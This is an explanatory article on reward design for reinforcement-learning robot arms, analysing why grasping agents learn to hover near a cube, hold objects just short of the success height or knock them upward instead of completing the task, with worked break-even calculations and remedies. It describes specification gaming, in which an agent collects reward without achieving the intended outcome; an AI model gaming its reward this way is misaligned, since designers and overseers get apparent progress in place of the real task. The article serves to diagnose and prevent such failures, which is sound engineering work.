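# Reward shaping that makes a grasping agent hover near its target, and how this compares with other specification-gaming failures

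## Why robots are paid for getting close, and what hovering is

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, a formula chosen by the designer turns the result into a number called the reward, and training gradually shifts the program toward behaviour that increases the reward. Engineers use this method to teach robot arms to pick things up, but they often find that rewarding only a completed grasp gives the program too few rewards to learn from. The usual remedy is reward shaping, which adds smaller rewards for steps along the way, especially for bringing the gripper near the object. Sometimes the arm then learns to bring its gripper near the object and leave it there, which is called hovering.

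### One arm, one cube, 150 steps

In this example, a robot arm with a two-fingered gripper is mounted on a table, and its task is to pick up a cube somewhere within reach. The *agent* is the program that controls the arm. Everything else, including the arm's motors, is part of the agent's environment.

At each time step, the agent receives a description of the *state* of the world, such as the joint angles, the cube's position and how far the gripper is open, and responds with an *action*. (Strictly, a state is a complete description, and a partial one, such as a camera image, is an observation.) In *Support2Sim* (2026), a project that trains robot arms in simulation, the agent acts ten times a second, and each action moves the hand by up to 2 centimetres, turns it by up to 10 degrees, and opens or closes the gripper. The *policy* is the rule that turns states into actions. In current work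 it is usually a neural network, and learning means adjusting the network's parameters.

An *episode* is one attempt at the task. Here it lasts 150 steps, or fifteen seconds at ten steps a second, and then the simulator resets the arm and the cube for the next attempt. Some designers also end the episode as soon as the arm has lifted the cube, a rule called success termination.

Training aims at the *return*, the sum of the rewards over an episode, and cares about a single step's reward only as a part of that sum. Designers usually discount later rewards:

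G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γ¹⁴⁹r₁₄₉

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the next, and so on. The *discount factor* γ is a number at or just below 1. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so the agent gains a little by being quick. In the cube task, the same reward on the last step would count for only 0.22. Murphy also explains that discounting at 0.99 amounts to assuming a one per cent chance, at every step, that the episode is about to end, which makes the agent look roughly a hundred steps ahead.

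OpenAI's *Part 1*, a teaching text on the field's key concepts, notes that in practice engineers often aim to maximise the undiscounted sum of rewards and use the discount factor only when the algorithm estimates future reward. It therefore helps to check which sum is being used when comparing two returns.

The policy starts out more or less random, and its actions keep a random component during training, so the arm tries slightly different things in similar situations. Many algorithms also learn an estimate of the return to expect from each state. They make an action more likely if it leads to a higher return than estimated, and less likely if it leads to a lower one. If every episode has exactly the same return, no action looks better than any other, and the algorithm has no basis for improving the policy.

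### Why random movement almost never produces a grasp

The most obvious reward for the cube task is 1 when the cube is in the air and 0 otherwise. This is a *sparse reward*, which the agent receives only when it completes the task. Its advantage is that, if the check for a lifted cube is sound, the agent can get the reward only by lifting the cube. Its drawback is that the agent's first success has to happen by accident.

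To lift the cube by accident, the gripper has to reach it, come down with its fingers open and one on each side, close at that moment, and then rise without opening again. A random policy has no tendency to do these things in order, and one stray command can undo the rest. *Support2Sim* partly addresses this by keeping the gripper closed after a grasp until the policy explicitly commands a release. It also sets a higher minimum for randomness in the gripper command than in the arm's movements, so the policy keeps trying out the fingers late into training.

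Even a robot that already knows how to perform a grasp seldom succeeds by luck. *Improving Data Efficiency of Self-supervised Learning for Robotic Grasping* (2019) reports that grasps attempted at random succeed 3% of the time. The robot in those attempts was given the whole grasping motion, while the agent in the cube task has to assemble it from small, unrelated movements.

Iten, Proshkin and colleagues (2026) observe in *Tactile Curiosity Drives Robot Interaction* that a gripper one centimetre above an object and a gripper pressing into it are in almost the same position, yet only the gripper in contact can teach the agent anything about grasping. Contact happens in only a tiny part of the space the arm can move through, so an agent that explores at random spends most of its training moving through empty air.

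Suppose a random policy lifted the cube once in 10,000 episodes. Those episodes would take 1.5 million steps, or nearly 42 hours of arm time, and yield a single reward of 1. Simulators shorten the wait by running many copies of the arm at once, but the algorithm still has to learn from one success among 9,999 episodes that returned zero.

Rewards that are not strictly sparse can also have this defect. *PiHand* (2026) trains simulated hands to move objects along set paths. Its reward depended on how well the object followed its path, so nothing a hand did before touching the object changed the reward. The two comparison methods, which had no earlier experience of objects, rarely reached the object or held it stably, and neither had learned anything meaningful after six hours of training. For these two methods, the researchers added a reward for reaching a pose from which the hand could grasp.

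### Paying for closeness

A *shaped reward*, which many papers call a dense reward, gives the agent reward for steps toward the goal as well as for reaching it. The most important part here is the *proximity reward*, which grows as the gripper gets closer to the object. Almost any random movement changes this distance slightly, so some actions receive more reward than others from the first episode onward. The algorithm learns from these differences, and the arm soon reaches for the object.

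Rewarding the arm for getting closer to the target can make a very large difference. *Object Manipulation via Visual Target Localization* (2022) compared the same system with and without this reward. The agent picked up the object in 81.2% of trials with the reward and 0.9% without it, even though it still received its other helper rewards, for visiting new places and for keeping the object in view.

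Designers rarely reward proximity alone. The reward in *HANDFUL* (2026), a study of grasping with a many-fingered hand, has separate terms for reaching, grasping and lifting. The reaching term is higher when the palm is near the block, the grasping term is higher when the fingers are close to it, and the lifting term increases as the block rises toward its goal. This is called a *staged reward*. *Support2Sim* trains on each of its tasks twice, once with a sparse reward and once with a staged reward that increases through approach, alignment, grasp, lift, transport and release. The staged version rewards closing the gripper only when the gripper is near the right point and the object is between its fingers.

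*RARM* (2026) lists several other ways around the first-success problem, including human demonstrations, people who step in during training, and rewards inferred from an expert's recorded movements. Another is to reward exploration. Iten and colleagues reward their agent for seeking out touch sensations that it cannot yet predict, and it learns to grasp without any task reward. Researchers still use the proximity reward because it is so easy to implement. A simulator already has the exact positions of the gripper and cube, and a single line of code turns them into a reward.

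The designer meant the reward for getting close to guide the gripper to the cube. But the agent usually receives this reward at every step while the gripper is near the cube, so the reward keeps adding to the total that training maximises even after the gripper arrives.

### What hovering looks like

An arm that ends up hovering looks at first as if it is learning to grasp. Early in training it flails. Then the gripper begins to drift toward the cube, and after more training it goes straight there, wherever the cube is. It stops a few centimetres short, or settles around the cube with its fingers open, and stays there, perhaps trembling slightly, until the 150 steps run out. Further training makes the approach quicker and smoother, but the arm still doesn't lift the cube.

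Engineers see hovering often enough that some design against it in advance. *DexPBT* (2023), which trains simulated arms with dexterous hands, describes a class of behaviour in which the agent stays "close but not quite at the goal" to keep collecting the proximity reward. In *Debugging a new RL manipulation environment*, Frizza (2026) reports that the movements were jittery and the gripper would come close to the cube but never lift it. In a post on NVIDIA's developer forum, *RL Lift env can't train successfully*, a user reports that a standard research arm had learned a lifting task while the user's own robot "could only go close but not pick up", even though its gripper could clamp when the user tried it in the simulator.

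When an agent learns to hover, its return can rise during training while its success rate, the share of episodes in which the arm picks up the cube, stays at zero. Suppose the proximity reward is between 0 and 1 per step and an episode lasts 150 steps. A flailing arm that averages 0.2 per step gets an undiscounted return of 30. An arm that reaches the cube in 30 steps and then gets 0.8 for each of the remaining 120 gets 96 from hovering, plus some reward from the approach. The return has more than tripled, which on a plot looks like the steady improvement engineers hope to see.

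For this reason, the return from a shaped reward is poor evidence that a robot can do its task, so a designer has to record the success rate separately. When choosing which saved version of a policy to keep, *Support2Sim* picks the one with the highest success rate and uses the shaped return only to break ties.

An agent hovers when it stays near the object, or at any intermediate stage, without completing the task. This need not happen in mid-air. With a staged reward, an arm can close its fingers on the cube and never lift it, or lift it slightly and never carry it to its destination.

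### Four causes, only some of them specification gaming

Four different faults can produce the same picture.

1. Hovering earns the most under the reward as written, because waiting beside the cube for the rest of the episode adds up to a higher return than lifting it, which a designer can check with a short calculation.
2. A grasp would earn more, but learning never finds it, because the policy sits in a *local optimum*, where small changes such as a clumsy touch that knocks the cube away lower the return although a quite different policy would raise it.
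3. The grasp is physically impossible in the simulator, as it was in Frizza's first version, where the cube was too large for the gripper and the policy had no command for closing it.
4. The reward signal misreads the scene, for instance when a *learned reward model*, a trained network that scores behaviour, often from camera images, gives a gripper in front of the cube the score of a gripper holding it.

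A video of the arm seldom shows which of these causes is responsible, and finding out takes separate tests of the reward, the simulator and the learning process. Two causes can also be present at once.

Hovering is often given as an example of *specification gaming*, which many writers call reward hacking. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues define it in *Specification gaming* (2020) as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". The best-known cases come from games and simulated robots, such as a racing boat that circles for points and never finishes the course. Krakovna and colleagues attribute such behaviour to a mistake in specifying the task, and explicitly not to a flaw in the learning algorithm.

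An arm that hovers because hovering gets the most reward fits the definition of specification gaming exactly. The designer wrote a *misspecified reward*, one that is highest for behaviour the designer didn't want, and the agent found that behaviour. An arm that gets reward because a model misclassifies its position as a grasp also fits, and Krakovna and colleagues count errors in learned rewards among the sources of gaming.

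An arm stuck in a local optimum does not fit the definition of specification gaming. A grasp would have earned more, so the arm is doing badly by the literal terms of its reward, and the fault lies in the learning. The case where a grasp is impossible is harder to classify. Krakovna and colleagues use "task specification" broadly enough to include the training environment, and they count the exploitation of simulator bugs as gaming, so a simulator in which no gripper can hold a cube is arguably a faulty specification. But the arm does not exploit that fault. It does the most rewarding thing still possible, and it would hover the same way even if the reward were faultless.

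## Calculating whether hovering pays

Whether hovering earns more than grasping depends on the reward per step near the object, the number of steps left, the reward for finishing, and the agent's chance of a successful grasp when it tries. The first three are usually in the code, so a designer can do most of the calculation by hand before training.

### The break-even bonus

Many simulated tasks use the same curve for the proximity reward:

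r = 1 − tanh(10d)

Here d is the distance in metres between the gripper and the object, and tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows. The reward is almost zero at 30 centimetres, 0.24 at 10 centimetres, 0.80 at 2 centimetres and 1 at zero distance. SAPIEN's *Basic Manipulation*, a tutorial for a robot simulator, uses this formula in a cube-lifting task. MotrixLab's *Franka Lift Cube*, from another simulator, uses the same formula multiplied by 1.5.

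In the 150-step cube task, suppose the gripper arrives 2 centimetres from the cube at step 10. The reward for the approach is the same whether the arm then hovers or lifts the cube, so the comparison omits it. If the arm hovers until step 150, it collects 140 × 0.80 = 112. If it lifts the cube at step 40 and success ends the episode, it collects 30 × 0.80 = 24, plus the success bonus. Lifting has the higher return only if the bonus exceeds 88.

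That 88 is the proximity reward for the 110 steps that success cancels. With a success bonus of 10, hovering would earn much more than grasping, even though the proximity reward never exceeds 1 per step.

The 2-centimetre distance is only an example. A gripper that settles around the cube with its fingers open can bring d close to zero and earn nearly 1 per step, in which case the bonus has to exceed 110. It is safer to base the calculation on the highest reward the arm could get without finishing.

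Discounting lowers the figure, because it shrinks the later rewards that the arm gives up by finishing. Seen from the step on which the arm lifts the cube, with n steps left, the bonus B has to satisfy

B > r × (γ + γ² + … + γⁿ)

With γ = 0.99 and n = 110, the sum in brackets is 66.2, and the break-even bonus falls from 88 to about 53. Discounting from the start of the episode, from arrival or from the lift gives the same break-even bonus, because moving the starting point multiplies both sides by the same number.

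A third option is to hover until the last moment and then lift the cube, which collects both the whole 112 and the bonus. Without discounting, this beats a prompt grasp however large the bonus is, because each step of delay adds 0.80 without reducing the bonus. With γ = 0.99, each step of delay also shrinks the bonus by 1%, so a prompt grasp is best once the bonus exceeds about 79 (0.80 × 0.99 ÷ 0.01). An agent can time its grasp this way only if its observations include the time remaining, which some designers add.

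Some training programs treat the time limit as an interruption rather than a real ending, and add the agent's own estimate of the rewards that would have followed. Hovering then counts as going on forever, so the bonus again has to exceed 79, whatever the time limit.

### When attempts usually fail

The figures above are for an arm that succeeds at every attempt, but early in training most attempts fail. Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability p, and a failed attempt knocks the cube off the table, so the proximity reward drops to almost nothing for the rest of the episode. An attempt at step 40 then earns p × B on average, compared with 88 from hovering, so the undiscounted bonus must exceed 88/p for the attempt to earn more. This threshold is 98 for an arm that succeeds nine times in ten, 177 for one that succeeds half the time, and about 1,770 for one that succeeds one time in twenty.

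With a bonus of 200, an arm that succeeds 90% of the time earns 180 on average by trying to lift and 88 by hovering. An arm that succeeds 5% of the time earns an average of 10 by trying. A competent lift earns the most, so the reward is not misspecified, but hovering is the better choice for any arm that succeeds less than 44% of the time. An arm that has stopped trying gets no practice, so training can end in a local optimum. A designer who calculates the rewards only for a competent grasp will miss this.

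Most failures cost less than the whole episode. If a failed attempt costs c in lost reward and the arm then goes back to hovering, one attempt pays when

B > 88 + c × (1 − p)/p

If a failure pushes the cube aside and the agent loses ten steps of proximity reward, c = 8. At p = 0.05, the bonus then has to exceed 240 instead of 1,770. Reducing the reward lost to each failure, for instance by putting a rim around the simulated table, can therefore discourage hovering as much as a very large increase in the bonus.

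### How the design of the reward changes the answer

The table repeats the calculation for other designs. All figures are undiscounted, count from arrival at step 10, and assume the grasp succeeds at step 40.

| Design | Hovering to the end | Lifting at step 40 | Bonus needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 steps, success ends the episode | 112 | 24 + bonus | more than 88 |
| The same with 300 steps | 233 | 24 + bonus | more than 209 |
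| 150 steps, cost of 0.5 per step | 42 | 9 + bonus | more than 33 |
| 150 steps, cost of 1 per step | −28 | −6 + bonus | none |
| 150 steps, reward of −d per step | −2.8 | −0.6 + bonus | none |
| 150 steps, success does not end the episode | 112 | 112 + bonus | anything above zero |

Without discounting, doubling the episode length more than doubles the bonus needed, because a successful grasp forfeits the hovering reward on every added step. Discounting limits this increase. At γ = 0.99, the break-even bonus rises from 53 to 74 when the episode grows to 300 steps, and it never exceeds 79. A designer who lengthens episodes to give a slow arm more time should recheck the bonus.

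**Success termination.** If the episode and the proximity reward both continue after a successful lift, the arm loses no reward by lifting. This is the case for the lifting task in robosuite, a simulation framework for robot learning, where every episode lasts a fixed number of steps, 1,000 by default. Before rescaling, the shaped reward gives up to 1 per step for reaching and another 0.25 for a grasp, and a lifted cube brings the total to 2.25. Over 150 steps, an arm that collects 24 in the first 40 steps and then hovers at 0.80 ends with 24 + 110 × 0.80, or 112. One that lifts at step 40 and keeps holding ends with 24 + 110 × 2.25, or about 272. Longer episodes increase the advantage of lifting.

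Risk also matters less. In robosuite's design, even if a failed attempt forfeits all remaining reward, trying has a higher expected reward than hovering once the arm succeeds more than 36% of the time (0.80 ÷ 2.25), however many steps remain. MotrixLab weights lifting at 30 and approach at 1.5, so if the arm can hold the cube until time runs out, trying is better than hovering from a success rate of about 4%.

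This calculation depends on the proximity reward continuing during the grasp. If the designer switches it off when the fingers close and gives a reward of 0.5 per step for holding the cube, the arm receives 0.30 less per step by grasping than by hovering.

The termination rule may be set outside the reward code. The *Setup* guide for ManiSkill, another robot simulator, describes a setting called ignore_terminations, which controls whether an environment resets when its task signals an ending. The same reward formula can favour hovering under one value of this setting and lifting under the other. For evaluation, the guide recommends switching these resets off and recording both whether the robot succeeded at any point and whether the task was still complete at the final step. An arm that lifts the cube and then drops it passes only the first check.

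Designs that end the episode once the arm gets close enough to the target need the same scrutiny. In *Towards Online Safety Corrections for Robotic Manipulation Policies*, Spalter, Roberts and Hiatt (2024) trained an arm to carry a peg to a target, using the same tanh curve. Once the agent had 97.5% of the reward, it received the full reward and the episode ended. If "full reward" means the maximum for a single step, an arm that stops just short of the threshold earns almost that much on every remaining step, while an arm that crosses it forfeits those later rewards. Their policy succeeded in every trial, but they counted a trial as a success if the peg was close to the target at the end of the episode, so an arm waiting just outside the threshold could also have passed.

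A designer can also penalise the arm for distance, with a reward of −d per step. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors*, did this with a real arm that had to pick up a small piece of candy using only its joint positions and the candy's starting position. The reward was minus the distance to the candy, plus rewards for a firm grasp and for lifting it. With a distance penalty, hovering at 2 centimetres gives a reward of −0.02 per step, so finishing avoids further penalties even without a bonus.

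The drawback is that ending the episode in any other way also avoids further penalties. Suppose the cube starts 30 centimetres away and the simulator ends the episode if the arm hits the table. An arm that hits the table on its first step receives a penalty of 0.3. An arm that approaches over ten steps, at an average distance of 15 centimetres, and then takes 30 steps to grasp receives a penalty of 1.5 + 0.6 = 2.1. The bonus has to exceed 1.8 for grasping to score better than crashing, or 36 if the arm succeeds one time in twenty and failure also ends the episode. One remedy is to penalize a crash for all the steps it cancels, as if the arm had spent them in the worst possible position.

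A fixed cost per step works on the same principle. If every episode has the same length, subtracting a constant from each step lowers all returns equally and doesn't change which behaviour scores best. If success ends the episode, a cost of k per step reduces the break-even bonus to (0.80 − k) × 110. A cost of 1 per step makes the net reward per step negative everywhere except at zero distance, so finishing promptly gives the highest return even without a bonus, and waiting until the last moment no longer has an advantage. Potential-based shaping, which a later section explains, instead rewards progress towards the cube, so staying still near it gives almost no reward.

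A positive reward for closeness is harmless when staying close is the task. Hu and colleagues applied the tanh curve to distances in camera images to train a policy that searches shelves and cabinets. They wanted the robot to find an object and keep its wrist camera on it so that a second policy could take over and grasp it.

### The same bias in imitation learning

Researchers found the same problem in imitation learning, where an agent learns from demonstrations instead of a handwritten reward. One common method trains a second network, the discriminator, to distinguish the expert's actions from the agent's, and rewards the agent for actions that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. If D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that an action came from the expert, a popular formula for the reward is −log(1 − D), which is always positive.

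*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) showed that this formula discourages an agent from ending an episode, however good the demonstrations are. In the paper's example, the expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. Another agent goes from state 1 to state 2 and back before following the expert's route. A fully trained discriminator gives the step from 1 to 2 a reward of about 0.3, the step to the goal about 0.48, and the step back about zero, because the expert never took it. With γ = 0.99, the total discounted reward is 0.77 for the direct route and 1.06 for the detour. The direct route would have the higher total only if the reward for the first step were less than about 2% of the reward for the last.

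One experiment tested how much the reward's sign alone could do on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls. Fixing the discriminator at 0.5 for every action removed all information about the expert and gave the robot the same positive reward at every step. The robot still reached about a third of the expert's score, because staying upright kept the reward coming. The positive sign did harm in two tasks with a simulated Kuka arm, which had to reach a block in as few steps as possible or push one block next to another. With the always-positive reward, the agent completely failed to imitate the expert, even with 600 human demonstrations.

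The formula log D has the opposite effect. Its rewards are always negative, so it encourages the agent to end the episode early. A third formula can give positive or negative rewards, but early in training the discriminator easily identifies the clumsy agent, so most rewards are negative and agents again tend to finish early.

Kostrikov and colleagues traced the bias to the reward assigned after an episode ends. Mathematically, the agent then enters an *absorbing state*, which it never leaves, and most programs implicitly give that state a reward of zero. Zero is lower than any reward from an always-positive function and higher than any from an always-negative one. They had the discriminator assign the absorbing state's reward instead. If the expert's episodes end in success, the discriminator learns that this state is typical of the expert and rewards the agent for reaching it. With this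 change, the agent quickly learned the Kuka tasks.

The hand-written bonus in the cube task has the same effect but is given only once. At γ = 0.99, an absorbing state that gives a reward of 0.80 per step forever would be worth 0.80 × 99, or about 79. With a bonus of that size, the agent gains nothing by waiting.

*DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks, tests for this bias with a pair of tasks in which the agent can either move back and forth between two states until time runs out or end the episode early. Every step gives a reward of +1 in one version and −1 in the other. An algorithm whose learned rewards are always positive will stay too long in the second version, and one whose learned rewards are always negative will leave too early in the first.

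Researchers have agreed less on the remedy. Kostrikov and colleagues had also tried calculating the absorbing state's value directly, as a sum over an infinite future, but found that training was much less stable. *LS-IQ* (2023) returned to the direct calculation, with one fixed reward for the expert's endings and another for the agent's. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) argued that the existing formulas fail in tasks that can end in several ways, and proposed a new one. The documentation of imitation, a software library, notes that even after the correction, the moment an episode ends gives the algorithm information about the task. It therefore recommends evaluating such algorithms only on episodes of fixed length.

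Other kinds of learned reward have the same weakness. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) studied rewards inferred from people's preferences. When tasks vary in length, training can leave the overall level of the reward undetermined, and whether ending the episode is desirable can depend on that level. *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (2023) notes more generally that counting everything after the end as zero undervalues finishing when rewards are positive and overvalues it when they are negative.

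The bias still affects work on robot arms. Scherer, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*, improve large pretrained robot policies with a reward learned from demonstrations. They warn that, where success ends the episode, positive learned rewards encourage agents to "stay alive" and never complete the task. They recommend capping the learned reward and subtracting the cap from the reward at every step, so that it is always negative. Some of the standard methods they compared against used a reward of −1 per step until success.

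### A procedure for checking a reward

The check needs only the reward code, the termination rules and the discount factor.

1. List every point at which the arm could stop and stay. For the cube task these include hovering beside the cube, gripping it on the table, and holding it just below the height that counts as success. Add every event that ends the episode early, such as a crash.
2. For each stopping point, find the highest reward per step available there and add it up over the remaining steps, discounted if the training algorithm discounts. For each early ending, add up the rewards until then and any penalty.
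3. Calculate the return for completing the task promptly. If success ends the episode, calculate it for completing at the last moment too.
4. Repeat the comparison with a success rate of perhaps 5%, including what a failed attempt costs.

SAPIEN's tutorial shows why the list should include more than hovering. Its code gives the proximity reward, plus a lifting reward that climbs from 0 to 1 as the cube rises 2 centimetres. At 2 centimetres the episode ends and the arm receives another 100. The code measures distance from a link in the wrist, roughly 10 centimetres behind the fingertips, so the proximity reward is only about 0.24 per step even in a good grasp. With 110 of the episode's 150 steps left, hovering around the cube or gripping it on the table earns about 26, far less than the 100 for lifting it.

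However, holding the cube at 1.9 centimetres earns 0.24 + 0.95 per step, or about 131 over the same 110 steps. Without discounting, lifting the cube almost to the required height and keeping it there earns the most of these behaviours. With γ = 0.99, holding earns 79, which is less than completing the lift, but holding earns more if more than about 190 steps remain. Raising the bonus to 150 would make a prompt lift earn more than any of the three stopping points at 150 steps, with or without discounting.

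## Writing the stages of a grasping reward

A staged reward has a test for success, a term for each step, a size for each term, and rules that switch the terms on and off. Agents often get stuck at the transition between stages because the reward can drop there before it rises. Writing the success test first helps, since every later choice depends on it.

### The success test

The success test is a yes-or-no check on the simulator's state. It triggers the success reward and determines the measured success rate, so a mistake in the test distorts both training and the measurement that should reveal a failure.

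ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.tabletop.pick_cube*, where a robot has to bring a cube to a target point, requires the cube to be within 2.5 centimetres of the target and the arm to be almost still. Without the second condition, a cube that swings past the target would count as a success. For stacking, ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.tabletop.stack_cube* requires that one cube is at rest on top of the other and that the gripper has let go. A test of position alone would pass a robot that holds the cube in place forever.

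In *Beyond Pick-and-Place*, Lee, Devin and colleagues (2021) trained robot arms to stack irregular blocks and found a successful stack "surprisingly difficult to define" for so many shapes. In simulation, their test requires the upper block to touch the lower one but not the robot or the basket. On the real robot, where they had only the blocks' estimated positions, the upper block's centre must be more than 2.5 centimetres above the lower one's and within 3 centimetres of it horizontally, with the gripper open. They apply the test at the last step of the episode. *HANDFUL* also tests for success at the last step, and runs every episode to its full length to encourage stable grasps.

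The rule for ending episodes is best chosen together with the success test. In a lifting task from IsaacLab-Arena's *Environment Setup and Validation*, a guide to building tasks for NVIDIA's Isaac Lab simulator, an episode ends only when the robot drops the object or five seconds have passed, so the robot loses the remaining reward if it drops the object but not if it succeeds.

### A stacking reward from 2017

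In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) give an early and unusually detailed account of what each stage contributes. They trained a simulated arm with a three-fingered gripper to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. An episode lasted 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds. At each step, the agent received a reward for the furthest stage it had reached.

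| Stage | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| The point where the fingertips would meet is in a box around the first brick | 0.125 |
| The first brick is at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| The bricks are stacked | 1.00 |
| Smooth term for approaching the first brick | 0 to 0.125 |
| Smooth term for bringing the held brick to the stacking position | 0.25 to 0.5 |

The researchers compared four versions of this reward, with ten agents for each. They repeated the comparison with an easier set of starting positions, in which some episodes began with the first brick already in the gripper.

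| Terms in the reward | Both bricks always start on the table | Some episodes start with a brick in the gripper |
|---|---|---|
| Stacking only | No progress | No progress |
| Grasping and stacking | Learns to grasp, very slowly | Some agents learn the whole task |
| Reaching, grasping and stacking | Learns to grasp much sooner, but gets no further | Better results |
| All of these plus the smooth terms | Learns the whole task | Learns it faster and more reliably |

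With the third version, agents that started from the table learned to hold the brick in the air but not to stack it, even though stacking earned more reward. Over 110 remaining steps, holding the brick earns 27.5, while holding it for 20 steps and then stacking it earns 5 + 90 = 95. But the reward stayed at 0.25 wherever the arm carried the brick, so nothing guided the agent towards the second brick. The smooth term provided this guidance, and with it agents learned the whole task in fewer than 10 million steps, equivalent to less than ten hours on 16 robots. Trained policies stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials from random starting positions.

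Popov and colleagues then removed the intermediate rewards and changed only where episodes began. For each episode, a policy that could already do the task ran for a random number of steps before the learning agent took over. Some episodes therefore began so close to success that random movement could finish the task, and others began further back. Rewarded only for stacking, all the agents learned the task within 1 million steps. The method avoids the errors of a staged reward, but it needs a demonstrator or a trained policy to supply the starting positions.

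### Reaching and closing the gripper

The reaching term should still rise noticeably as the gripper approaches from far away. For picking up a cube, ManiSkill uses 1 − tanh(5d), which is gentler than the 1 − tanh(10d) in the earlier calculations. At 30 centimetres, the gentler curve gives 0.09 and the steeper one less than 0.01. But the gentler curve also gives more reward for hovering, with 0.90 per step at 2 centimetres instead of 0.80, so closing the last 2 centimetres adds only 0.10 per step.

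A reward for closing the fingers must come only after the gripper is in position, because closed fingers can't go around a cube. Lee and colleagues reward closing only when the reaching term exceeds 0.9, which by their formula means within about 2.3 centimetres of the object. Closing on empty air within that distance gives at most half of the closing reward, and the full amount requires the grasp sensor to detect an object. *Meta-World* (2019), a widely used set of simulated manipulation tasks, scores how well the fingers enclose the object. In one version of its grasping term, closing the gripper adds to the reward only once this score exceeds 0.97.

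A looser condition on the grasp reward gives the agent another place to stop. *FOCUS* (Grigorov, Darvish and Vijaykumar, 2026) includes the full reward code for several tasks built in Isaac Lab. In its lifting task, closing the fingers earns up to 8 per step anywhere within 7 centimetres of the cube, even if the cube is not between them. Raising the cube above 4 centimetres adds 15, so lifting still earns much more, but a designer should also check whether the agent stops with its gripper closed and empty.

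A successful grasp can still be wrong for the next stage. Popov and colleagues found that their reward terms for reaching and grasping produced grasps that were unsuitable for stacking. *HANDFUL* addresses this by training nine grasping policies that use different fingers or approach the object differently. The policies succeeded about 95% of the time on average, with little variation, so grasping success hardly distinguished them. *HANDFUL* therefore trains a second task from each grasp, such as pressing a button while still holding the block, and keeps the grasps that lead to the most successes.

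### Lifting: paying for height or for new progress

The simplest lifting term rewards the agent for the object's height at every step. Holding the object just below the required height can then earn more reward than finishing the lift, as in SAPIEN's tutorial.

Nouri, Mohammadi and Cruz (2026), in *Demonstration-Free Skill Composition for Navigation and Manipulation*, ran into this while training a simulated arm to pick up a cube. An earlier reward of theirs paid for absolute height, and the agent exploited it by hovering at an intermediate height. They replaced it with a reward for new progress only:

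Δ(x) = max(0, x − highest x so far in this episode)

In their lifting stage, x is the cube's height in metres, and the reward is 500 × Δ(x), plus 5 for reaching the target height, which is 10 centimetres by the end of training. Each new centimetre therefore adds 5 to the reward, but only once. Raising the cube to 9 centimetres gives a total of 45, and holding it there adds nothing. Raising it the last centimetre adds another 5, plus the 5 for reaching the target.

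The paper gives no success rates for the old reward, so the size of the improvement is unknown. With the new progress term, an agent that learned the whole task as a single policy reached the researchers' standard of 95% success in 14 of 15 training runs. The other run had not reached it after a million steps.

The new reward depends on the history of the episode as well as the current state. If the cube rises from 4 to 5 centimetres, the agent earns 5 when that is a new record and nothing when the cube has already been higher. Nouri and colleagues list the positions of the gripper and cube among the observations, but not the cube's highest point so far. Two situations that look identical to the agent can therefore lead to different rewards, and its estimate of future return can only average the two. Adding the record height to the observations lets the agent tell them apart. Another problem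 is that if the cube slips from 8 centimetres back to the table, lifting it again earns nothing until it passes 8 centimetres. Potential-based shaping avoids the need for a record by taking reward away when the cube goes down.

The lifting term also needs a condition that the robot is lifting the cube, because otherwise an arm can collect the reward by knocking the cube into the air. The risk is greatest with a reward for new progress, since a single bounce to 10 centimetres would earn the full 50. Nouri and colleagues therefore reward height only while a finger pad touches the cube. MotrixLab requires the hand to be within 5 centimetres of the cube, which doesn't prove that the hand is holding it, and SAPIEN's tutorial has no such condition. A designer also has to choose which point on the object to measure, as Popov and colleagues learned from an agent that earned its grasping reward by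 flipping the brick.

### Placing and letting go

To place an object, the gripper has to let go of it, which can stop the rewards for grasping and lifting. If it does, the reward for placing has to make up for losing both.

ManiSkill's stacking task handles this by replacing the reward at each stage instead of adding to it. Reaching earns up to 2 per step. Once the gripper holds the cube, the reward becomes 4 plus up to 1 for closeness to the stacking position. Once the cube is on top of the other, the reward becomes 6 plus up to 1 for opening the gripper and keeping the cube still. Success earns 8. In ManiSkill's simpler task of bringing a cube to a target point, the robot never has to let go, so the reward terms for reaching, grasping and placing can be added together.

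Lee and colleagues add a final stage that rewards moving the gripper to a point 10 centimetres above the stacked block, which requires releasing the block.

The pick-and-place code in Grigorov and colleagues rewards holding a block above its target more than the later stage of releasing it. Holding the block just over 3 centimetres directly above the target earns almost 7 per step before weighting: 2 for lifting, about 2.9 for the block's closeness to the target, 1 for being in position, and nearly 1 for the gripper's closeness to the block. Opening the fingers slightly while still holding the block earns more. Letting go ends the first three rewards and adds a release reward of 3, so the total, including all other rewards still available, is at most 5.2.

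By these figures, holding the block above the target earns more than releasing it, and a success test that checked only the block's position would not distinguish the two. The release reward would have to exceed the reward the robot loses by letting go, and begin only once the fingers have left the block. As a useful safeguard, the code gives the release reward only if the robot has carried the block earlier in the episode, so pushing the block into place with open fingers does not earn it. This condition makes the reward depend on history, as the reward for new progress does.

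### The brick that stayed unstacked

Even when the final stage gives the most reward, the agent may have to go through a period of little or no reward to reach it. Popov and colleagues describe an agent that held its brick instead of stacking it, because the grasping reward would stop before the stacking reward began. They don't say how long the gap was, but their reward table is enough to show its effect.

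Suppose the arm holds one brick above the other with 100 steps left, and the grasping reward stops ten steps before the bricks join. Without discounting, holding on earns 100 × 0.25 = 25. Stacking earns nothing for ten steps and then 1 per step for the remaining 90, a total of 90. An agent that always succeeds does better by stacking whenever at least 14 steps remain.

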